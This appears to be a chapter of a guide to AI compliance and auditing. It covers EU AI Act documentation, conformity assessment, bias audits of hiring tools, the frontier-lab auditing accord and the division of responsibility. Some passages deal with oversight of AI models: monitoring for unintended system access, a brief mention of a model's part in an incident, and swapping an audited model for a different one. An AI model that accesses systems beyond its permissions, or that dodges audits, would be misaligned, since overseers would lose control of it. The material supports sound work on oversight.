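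| Data | Where the training applications came from, who labelled them, which records the developers removed |
| Metrics and their justification | Precision, recall and selection rates, because accuracy alone would hide the rejected qualified applicants |
| Group results | Recall of 84% for men and 74% for women |
| Known limits | The tool misreads some foreign diplomas |
| Human oversight | How a recruiter can see the reasons for a score and overrule it |
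| Instructions for use | The thresholds the company tested, with precision and recall at each |

Some requirements in the annex are easy to overlook. The responsible people must date and sign the test reports. The provider must explain any trade-offs it made between technical solutions and describe how the system interacts with other software. That description quickly gets longer if the company adds an agent that books interviews and sends letters. Nannini and colleagues advise providers of agents to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

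The file must also list the harmonised standards the provider applied. If there are none, it must describe in detail how the provider met each requirement. Only the quality management standard has appeared so far, so the company would have to write this longer description for data, bias, accuracy and human oversight. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form that the Commission has to design.

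Developers' ordinary documentation contains little of what a technical file needs. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had a language model search the documentation of a résumé-ranking tool for 44 facts that bear on its legal classification, and it found six. Some of the 44 concern prohibited practices, which few developers would think to mention, and nobody had written the documents with the AI Act in mind. Even so, a company that bases its technical file on existing documentation should expect to write most of it from scratch.

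### A weak entry and an adequate one

A weak entry on the selection rates of men and women might read:

> We tested the tool thoroughly for bias. Differences between men and women are small and in line with industry practice.

An adequate entry might read:

> On 14 September 2026 we ran version 3.2 on 2,000 applications kept out of training (test set 7). At a threshold of 70, it selected 360 of 1,200 men (30%) and 184 of 800 women (23%). The impact ratio is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.89. Our test plan of 3 August 2026 requires a measured ratio of at least 0.80, so this version did not meet the requirement. Decision record 14 names the person responsible and gives the cause, the action taken and the reasons. We also tested 40 applicants with the gender entry "divers". The tool selected 9 of them, but the group is too small for a conclusion. We did not test other thresholds.

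Nobody could show that the weak entry is false, because "small" and "thoroughly" have no fixed meaning. With the second entry, a checker can recalculate the ratio and the interval, rerun version 3.2 on test set 7, and confirm that the plan predates the test. The checker can also ask for decision record 14 and judge the reasons in it. The second entry reports a failure, but it is much better evidence than the reassuring one. It could be wrong, for instance if test set 7 doesn't represent the people who apply, but a checker might discover that.

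### From a requirement to a verification activity

That entry covers a single test, and the company also needs to know which other tests and records the Act requires. Buscemi and colleagues developed a method for identifying them. They sort the duties for high-risk systems into eleven requirements. Seven follow an EU expert group's principles for trustworthy AI, such as transparency, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. The researchers then break each requirement into sub-requirements and attach activities that a checker can carry out, drawing on standards, audit manuals and research. They label each activity as a control or a test, and by whether it concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

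Human oversight, which Article 14 of the Act requires, has three sub-requirements in their scheme:

- For "human in the loop", the checker confirms that a person can take control at any time, that supervisors can intervene, and that the organisation has defined how it oversees the system.
- For user autonomy, the checker looks at information and consent, user preferences, and whether users can switch the AI functions off.
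- For oversight mechanisms, the checker looks for logs that reveal tampering.

For the hiring tool, an assessor would look for a way to overrule a score, a document listing who may do so, and a log of each time somebody did.

All seven activities under human oversight are controls, so the company could pass every one even if its customers' recruiters never disagreed with a score. The company could test oversight by showing recruiters some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they correct. Buscemi and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive and that the requirements could be divided in other ways, so the method allows the company to add such a test.

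### Checklists and assurance cases

A list of activities like this one is a checklist, and the checker ticks off each item that is present. The alternative is an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about a system, usually that it is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft.

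Suppose the company corrects its tool and claims that, at a threshold of 70, the tool now misses qualified women at most five percentage points more often than qualified men. This claim holds only if the panel's labels are sound, the test applications resemble those that employers will receive, and employers use the threshold that the company tested. An assurance case has to give evidence for each condition. The company would find that it has none for the last, because employers can change the threshold. It could restrict the settings, test more of them or narrow its claim.

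A checklist could easily miss this problem. The weak entry above would get a tick for "group results" because it mentions them. But checklists are quick and remind people to cover subjects they would rather avoid, and two checkers will usually get the same result.

Assurance cases have the opposite weakness, because the people who write them choose what to argue and usually want to reach a favourable conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but in his official review of 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work of preparing it.

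Article 11 requires the technical file to demonstrate compliance, so a provider needs to argue that its system complies as well as supply the contents listed in Annex IV. The sensible course for the hiring company is to use the annex to check that nothing is missing, write a short assurance case for each limit it has set, and have somebody outside the development team check the reasoning for flaws.

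### Internal control and notified bodies

The provider's next step is the conformity assessment, which can take two forms. Under internal control, the provider does the assessment itself, following the three steps in *Annex VI*. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical file to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring after sale match the file.

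The other form involves a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for this work. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the quality management system and the technical file, and supervises the management system afterwards. It can access the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can also examine the trained model, but only if other ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient.

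| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, including recruitment | Internal control |
| Biometric systems | A choice of either route if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

The hiring company therefore assesses its own tool. A provider of face recognition software would currently need a notified body, because the standards that would allow it to choose self-assessment do not exist yet. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the software, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

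Notified bodies may be hard to find. In early 2026, no organisation had been designated under the AI Act. The Commission's NANDO database shows which have been designated since. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that an organisation may do assessments under the Act only after a state has verified its competence and reported the designation to the Commission and the other states.

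The European Union's Digital Omnibus tries to relieve the shortage. It lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices submit a single application for designation under both the product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for this. Under certain conditions, these bodies may also assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act. According to the recitals, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would end about six months before the high-risk duties for products begin, so it mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. It does not help providers of biometric systems outside regulated products, who need a newly designated body by December 2027.

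### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the Act's requirements and makes the provider responsible for that statement. The provider then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software like the hiring tool. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the marking. The hiring tool's marking will have no number, so an employer can see that the provider alone assessed it.

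Finally, the company registers itself and the tool in an EU database that is largely open to the public. The entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, but the technical file stays private. A rejected applicant could therefore look up the tool's declared accuracy, but perhaps not its results for women, because the Act requires the instructions to give results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

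### Providers assessing their own systems

An obvious objection to internal control is that the provider assesses its own work. The company that decides whether the hiring tool passes also earns money if it does. It chose the metrics, test data and limits, and no authority needs to see the file before the tool goes on sale.

According to the Act's recitals, the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" and relied on internal control instead, partly because professional certifiers have less experience with risks such as discrimination than with product safety. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to other listed uses, including recruitment.

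Cost is another argument. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that complying with the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The study behind the assessment estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These figures predate the final law and its first standard, so they are only a rough guide. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also cite a warning from other research that small companies may face high costs because few people have both the legal and technical knowledge needed for the documentation.

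On these estimates, verification costs little compared with building a management system, so saving money is a weak reason to do without an outside check. Better reasons are the shortage of assessors and the lack of standards on bias and accuracy. Without those standards, an outside assessor would have no agreed limits to apply and might do little more than confirm that the company had followed its own limits.

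Internal control also relies on enforcement after the sale. Authorities can demand the file and fine a provider that breaches its duties. Equality bodies can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. But somebody has to request the file, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain. In recruitment, self-assessment is therefore defensible only if authorities inspect files without waiting for complaints. Inspecting a random sample each year would cost far less than assessing every system beforehand, and it would give every provider a reason to write entries that would pass an inspection.

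### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

The provider's file cannot cover everything that happens at a particular employer. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to assess, before they first use a high-risk system, how their use of it may affect fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A municipal hospital in Germany that uses the hiring tool to recruit nurses must do this assessment, while an ordinary private employer there is exempt.

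The hospital has to describe how it will use the scores in its hiring, for how long and how often, and which groups of people this will affect. It must identify the likely harms, explain who will oversee the tool, and set out what it will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. If it has already done a data protection impact assessment, it can reuse the relevant parts. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, but doesn't need the authority's approval.

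A draft questionnaire for this purpose appeared on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and its questions follow the order of Article 27. A draft notice explains who must do an assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is looking for deployers to try the questionnaire on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool, from 2 December 2027, when the duty starts.

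A template can make sure that the hospital considers each subject, but the hospital still depends on the provider for much of the evidence. If the provider says only that differences between men and women are "small", the hospital can't say much about the risk of discrimination.

The hospital also has to judge how serious each risk is. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a separate method for EU-funded AI researchers, which rates both the likelihood and the severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. The method uses no numerical scores and does not allow averaging across rights. The ban on averaging would suit the hospital too, because an average could hide a high risk of discrimination among low risks to privacy, free expression and other rights.

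## Independent validation and outside audits

The AI Act allows a company that sells a hiring tool to assess the tool itself, so an employer may want a second opinion from someone who gains nothing from the sale. An audit is meant to provide this by having someone other than the developers examine a system or organisation against stated criteria. That definition includes auditors who work for the same company as the developers, so a favourable report can be very valuable or almost worthless, depending on how independent the auditor is.

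To judge an audit's independence, an employer should ask who chose the auditor, who paid, what criteria the auditor used, what the auditor could examine, who sees the report and what happens after a bad result. Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool picks the auditor, asks only for selection rates at a cutoff score of 60, and keeps the right to withhold the report. Even if the auditor makes no mistakes, the employer learns little, because it uses a cutoff of 70 and the vendor could have withheld an unfavourable report.

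The table shows the answers to these questions for four American schemes: banks' checks on their own models, New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, a voluntary agreement between the White House and six AI companies, and a California law on designated auditors.

| | Bank model validation | New York City bias audit | White House Accord | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The bank | The employer or the tool's vendor | The AI developer | The audited company |
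| Who pays | The bank | The employer or vendor | The developer | Usually the audited company, but never by result |
| Criteria | The bank's own policies, informed by regulators' guidance | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Whether the developer's controls work | The auditor's own methods, which it submits to the state |
| Access | Broad for the bank's own models, often limited for bought ones | Left largely to the auditor | Not specified | Not specified |
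| Who sees the report | Managers and bank examiners | The public sees a summary | A committee of the board | The audited company |
| After a bad result | The bank corrects, restricts or replaces the model | No automatic consequence | The committee ensures a repair | No automatic consequence |

In every column, the organisation being examined chooses its examiner. In the EU, providers generally also choose the notified bodies that assess some high-risk systems.

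### Model validation in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold against losses. In 2011, American regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance on checking these models. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. Validators need the competence to understand the mathematics, incentives that don't favor approval, such as a bonus that doesn't depend on it, and influence, including managers who will support them when they block a model.

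Suppose a bank's developers build a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Validators who had no part in building it start by examining its design. If the training data come from years of rising house prices, the validators ask how the model would perform when prices fall. They may also build a simpler model to see whether the complicated one is any better.

Later, the validators compare the model's predictions with what happened. If it predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 320 borrowers defaulted, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but a recession might. The validators have to work out whether the model is flawed or economic conditions were unusually bad. They can then ask the developers to recalibrate the model, limit its use to certain loans or advise the bank to stop using it. However, the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid,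 just as an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the comparison of predictions with outcomes, but it is looser in several ways:

- SR 11-7 generally expected validators to be people who neither developed nor used the model. SR 26-2 still asks for enough independence to stay objective, but makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".
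- SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 lets the frequency vary with the model and its purpose.
- SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with significant model risk may also find it relevant.
- A bank that ignores SR 26-2 will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

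The new wording makes weak validation harder to spot. An outsider can check within minutes whether the validators report to the head of development, but judging the rigour of their work may take weeks. The agencies are right, though, that a separate department can approve everything it reviews.

The largest change for AI is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. A bank that scores loan applications with a conventional model therefore has federal guidance on validating it. If the bank instead uses a language model to read the applications and recommend decisions, the guidance says only that the bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

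There is a case for the exclusion, because methods designed for numerical estimates are a poor fit for systems that write text or take actions. But banks have less experience with these models than with any others, which is a reason to check them more carefully. The exclusion may be temporary. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

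### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop or distribute the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

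The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the rules require the auditor to compare "scoring rates" instead. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the sample median.

The choice of cutoff can make a large difference to the impact ratio. Of the 2,000 applicants in the hiring company's test, about 1,000 score above the median. If 620 of these are men and 380 are women, the scoring rates are 620/1,200, or 51.7%, for men and 380/800, or 47.5%, for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.92. At the threshold of 70, which determines who gets an interview, the ratio is 0.77. An auditor could correctly publish the first ratio without anyone learning the second.

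The required calculations also leave out age and disability. Gemma Galdon Clavell and Rubén González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas built software to automate the audits. Their 2025 paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the problems they encountered.

A low ratio does not require the employer to stop using the tool. It may help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination, so employers have a reason not to publish it.

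#### Why a missing audit proves little

Few audits have appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that applicants are supposed to be able to find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, each less than 5% of the employers checked.

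These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not use such a tool at all and others may use one in a way the law does not cover. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and the recruiter's judgement 60% is not covered and need not publish anything.

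Each employer decides whether the law covers it, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have selected people from different groups at similar rates, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them.

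The AI Act handles a similar discretion better because it requires a provider that claims an exemption from the high-risk rules to record its reasons. If New York required the same of employers, its inspectors would have a record to check.

#### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

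RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 potential cases. The auditors faced the same uncertainty about who was covered, so some of the 17 may not be violations. Even so, the gap suggests that the city's inspectors missed problems that were visible from outside.

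The Comptroller's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, also says the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants to those employers often don't know a tool has screened them.

The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Better inspections would help, but neither step stops employers from deciding for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers them.

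Illinois instead prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and requires notice, under amendments in force since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The prohibition applies whether or not the system has been audited, but someone still has to detect the discrimination.

### Outside auditors for frontier developers

Developers of the most capable models have mostly relied on their own tests and on voluntary tests by government institutes. On 29 September 2026, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised more regular testing when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI).

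*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control described in the two-page accord. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models for behaviour such as helping with cyberattacks or accessing computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company corrects any problems.

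On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date too.

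Each company writes its own standards, and the auditors may start work a month before those standards exist. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline set so far by signing a contract with an auditor, before any testing has been done.

The accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Reporting the findings to a board committee is still better than reporting them only to the managers whose work is being criticised. But the public will see the findings only if the company chooses to publish them.

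Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the omissions are plain from the accord's terms.

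#### California's designated auditors

California has begun to define those qualifications. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The framework is voluntary and the law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

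Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free from the audited company's control. That company may pay them at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures to suspend or remove an organisation, for example for misrepresentation in its audit reports.

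No developer has to hire one of these organisations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft of the bill would have helped certified developers in lawsuits over injury or property damage, because courts would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. This is better for injured people, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

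A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public state register may sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must refuse an audit if a financial or business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law does not include this provision.

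California's rules come too late for the first audits under the White House Accord. The criteria for designation may appear a year after the companies hire their auditors, and the register may follow a year later.

### What an auditor needs to see

The simplest form of access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read the outputs, without needing the program code or the company's explanation. An auditor of the hiring tool could submit 500 applications twice, once with a man's first name and once with a woman's. If the version with the man's name scores three points higher on average, the auditor has good evidence that the name affects the score, because nothing else changed.

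Querying a model is much less useful for finding out why the scores differ or for ruling out rare failures. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need access to the model's internals and information about how its developer built it.

| Access | What an auditor of the hiring tool could learn |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing a name, a date of birth or a file format changes the score |
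| The model's internals | Which small changes to an application would move the score most, and which parts of the model respond to them |
| Training data and labels | Whether test applications were also in the training set, and whether the labels copy old hiring decisions |
| Staff and internal records | How many versions failed before one passed, and who approved a change to the limit |
| Employers' records | Which thresholds employers use, and how often recruiters overrule a score |

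Access to a model's internals matters most when the auditor is looking for something that ordinary inputs seldom reveal. An auditor who has a language model's parameters can train the model further on a dangerous task and see whether it regains an ability that the developer had apparently removed. An auditor who can only query the model may not find a prompt that reveals the ability.

Auditors can learn things from staff and records that they could not learn from the model. For example, an auditor may find nothing wrong with the final test, but learn from an engineer that it was the twentieth attempt on the same data.

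According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the New York rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors can therefore examine very different things and both comply, and an employer comparing their summaries may not notice the difference.

Banks have the same problem when they buy a model, since the vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret. The Federal Reserve's guidance still calls for validation, including checks of the model's results against real outcomes. A bank can run these checks on its own customers' records, but it will learn about a flaw only after the flaw has affected some customers.

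Developers have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. A copy of a frontier model's parameters would be valuable to a competitor or a hostile state, and training data may contain personal information. These concerns usually justify controlling access rather than refusing it. An auditor can run tests on the developer's own computers without taking a copy of the model, or read sensitive records in a supervised room.

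The auditor should also confirm that the audited version is the one on sale. This check is easy to overlook, but without it a company could submit one model for audit and sell another. One way to check is to compare the digital fingerprint of the audited model file with that of the version customers receive. A digital fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file.

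### Paying the auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Even without demanding a good result, the company can apply pressure by narrowing the audit's scope, delaying access or hiring someone else next time. Desai warns especially about firms that assess controls they helped to design.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer for things other than fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by Senator McNerney's office, describes an investigation by METR, which evaluates frontier models, into an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. It also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Few non-profit organisations could easily replace a gift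 of that size, and an investigator's model might share blind spots with the model under investigation, though neither fact shows that METR reached a wrong conclusion.

#### Random assignment

The strongest evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

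The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It also depended on a clear limit and on measurements that others could repeat. Selection rates nearly meet those conditions, but a judgement that a frontier model's remaining risk is "acceptable" does not. Two honest auditors could disagree about it, and a repeat audit would not settle who was right.

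#### Accreditation and liability

Accreditation means an outside body checks an auditor's competence and impartiality. Desai recommends it where appropriate, along with minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of the auditor's work. This would exclude the least competent firms, but an accredited auditor would still want to keep its clients. Accreditation also can't make up for inadequate audit criteria. A highly qualified auditor who calculates only what New York requires will still miss the gap in recall between men and women.

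Making AI auditors liable to people such as rejected applicants for careless reports would give them a reason to resist pressure. American investors can already sue financial auditors over false statements in the accounts that accompany a share offering. But a court judging an AI audit would have to know what a careful auditor would have done, which is hard to establish when the profession has not agreed on the tests. Auditors might also respond by narrowing their scope or filling their reports with disclaimers. Liability would therefore work better once the criteria are firmer. Until then, removal from a register, as AB 1405 provides, is easier to apply to clear misconduct such as hiding a conflict of interest.

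#### Too few auditors

All these remedies require enough auditors. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither background is enough for every part of an AI audit. Strict rules on conflicts make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. If only four firms can test such a model and two of them advise its developer, only two are left for a random draw.

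Audit teams that combine former employees of AI developers with people who have no such ties can ease the shortage of qualified auditors. An engineer who left a developer years ago may be a better auditor than someone who has never trained a model. The team should disclose these ties, and someone without them should sign the report.

Hiring tools are an easier place to start, since calculating selection rates takes ordinary statistical skills. New York City could charge employers a fee, pick an auditor for each tool from an approved list, and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the work. It would also have to require results at the thresholds employers actually use. Otherwise, even auditors chosen this way would keep publishing a ratio of 0.92 for a tool whose ratio at the interview stage is 0.77.

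## Assigning responsibility and human review

An auditor who finds that the hiring tool's impact ratio is 0.77 rather than 0.92 usually has no power to correct the tool. Someone at the provider or the employer has to do that, and the two organizations should agree on who it will be before anything goes wrong.

Accountability means that one party must answer to another for something and faces a consequence if the answer is inadequate. The political scientist Mark Bovens proposed a similar definition in 2007. The policy "the company is responsible for fairness" leaves out whom the company answers to and what happens if it fails. A complete version would be "the head of product answers to the board for any gap in recall above five points, and the board can withdraw the tool".

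One fault can make several parties accountable to different people. If a hiring tool misses too many qualified women, the vendor's head of product answers to the board, the vendor answers to its customers and to the market surveillance authority, and the employer answers to the women it rejected. The authority can demand the technical file, while a rejected applicant may want compensation.

### Responsibilities inside the provider

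The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes in some detail how a company should divide these responsibilities. Its Commitment 8 binds only signatories whose models pose systemic risk, but other companies can borrow the scheme. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment, lists four responsibilities. The Code suggests who should hold each one:

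- **Oversight:** a committee of the board supervises how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, helps with risk assessments and checks how the owners manage the risks.
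- **Assurance:** an internal auditor, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

The people who build the product are responsible for its risks because they can change it. They also gain the most from a quick release, so the Code assigns monitoring to others. Signatories must provide the people, money, information and computing power that each role needs. A chief risk officer is less independent if they have to ask the head of product for computing time to run a test.

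The hiring company has a similar duty under Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a framework setting out the responsibilities of management and staff. With twelve employees, it can't create four new posts, but it could make the head of product the owner, have the finance director check the test results, and ask a board member who isn't involved in daily business to supervise them both.

As owner, the head of product must see the test results before a release, have a budget for repairs, and be able to stop the release even if the sales director has promised customers a date. They must also be able to withdraw a version that customers already use. If the head of product can only raise concerns, the person who can overrule them is the real owner, and the company's records should name that person.

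### Logs that can reconstruct a decision

People can answer for a decision only if they know how it was made, so Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the records must contain at a minimum, such as who verified a match, but it has no such list for recruitment. Nannini and colleagues describe two draft standards on logging, but until those are final, the hiring company has to decide what to record.

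A good way to decide is to imagine an applicant who scored 68 and wants to know, months later, what happened. To reconstruct the decision, the company and the employer would need:

- the application as the tool read it, after any conversion from a scan
- the version of the tool and of any language model inside it
- the score, the time and any warning on the recruiter's screen
- the threshold in force, who set it and when
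- who reviewed the application, what they opened, and whether and why they changed the outcome
- the final decision and the message to the applicant

If the log shows that the tool read a scanned diploma as a blank page, the provider needs to fix the tool. If it shows that the employer raised the threshold from 65 to 70 the day before, the employer should explain the result. An agent that books interviews and sends letters needs a longer log that records each action it took and whose permission it used.

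Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This can be too short, since an applicant in many American states has 300 days to file a federal discrimination charge, and California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. But logs contain personal data about applicants and show how quickly each recruiter works, so the employer should restrict access to them. In Germany, a works council also has a say over any system that can monitor staff.

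### Responsibility along the supply chain

The table shows who answers for four typical faults under EU law.

| Fault | Who answers first | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain too few older applicants | The provider | The employer retrained the tool on its own records |
| The threshold excludes too many qualified people | The employer, which sets it | The provider recommended that threshold |
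| Nobody told applicants about the tool | The employer | Nothing, even if the provider promised to send the notice |
| The underlying language model changes and scores shift | The provider of the hiring tool | The model's maker supplied wrong documentation |

Under discrimination law, an employer is responsible for its hiring decisions even if it relied on someone else's software. Applicants therefore don't have to work out whether the employer or the software provider was at fault before they complain. If the employer is held liable, it can try to recover its losses from the provider.

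The last row is the hardest for the provider, because a small company has little influence over the maker of a large language model. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The hiring company should ask for notice of changes and the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

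#### Contracts that shift the risk

A contract can determine who finally pays, but it does not bind the authorities or the applicants. Suppose the hiring company's contract caps its liability at one year's fees (€20,000), and a discrimination case over faulty training data costs the employer €150,000. The employer bears €130,000 of the loss, although it never saw the data and could not have corrected them.

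Such a cap gives the provider less reason to look for faults. A better contract would make each side liable for the losses it can prevent. The provider would pay for faults in the data and the model, and the employer would pay for its choice of threshold and for uses that the instructions exclude. Large employers can negotiate these terms, but small ones usually have to accept the provider's standard contract.

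#### Small employers

A firm with 30 applicants a year can't inspect the model or its training data, and has too few applicants to compare groups itself. Article 26 still requires it, as a deployer, to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

Before buying a system, an organization can make a few inexpensive checks. It can ask the supplier for precision, recall and selection rates by group at the threshold it plans to use, see whether it can export the logs, and try the name-swapping test on 20 old applications. A trade association could commission one proper audit for all its members at little cost to each. A supplier that won't give any of them its results by group is probably one to avoid.

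### What the law expects of a human reviewer

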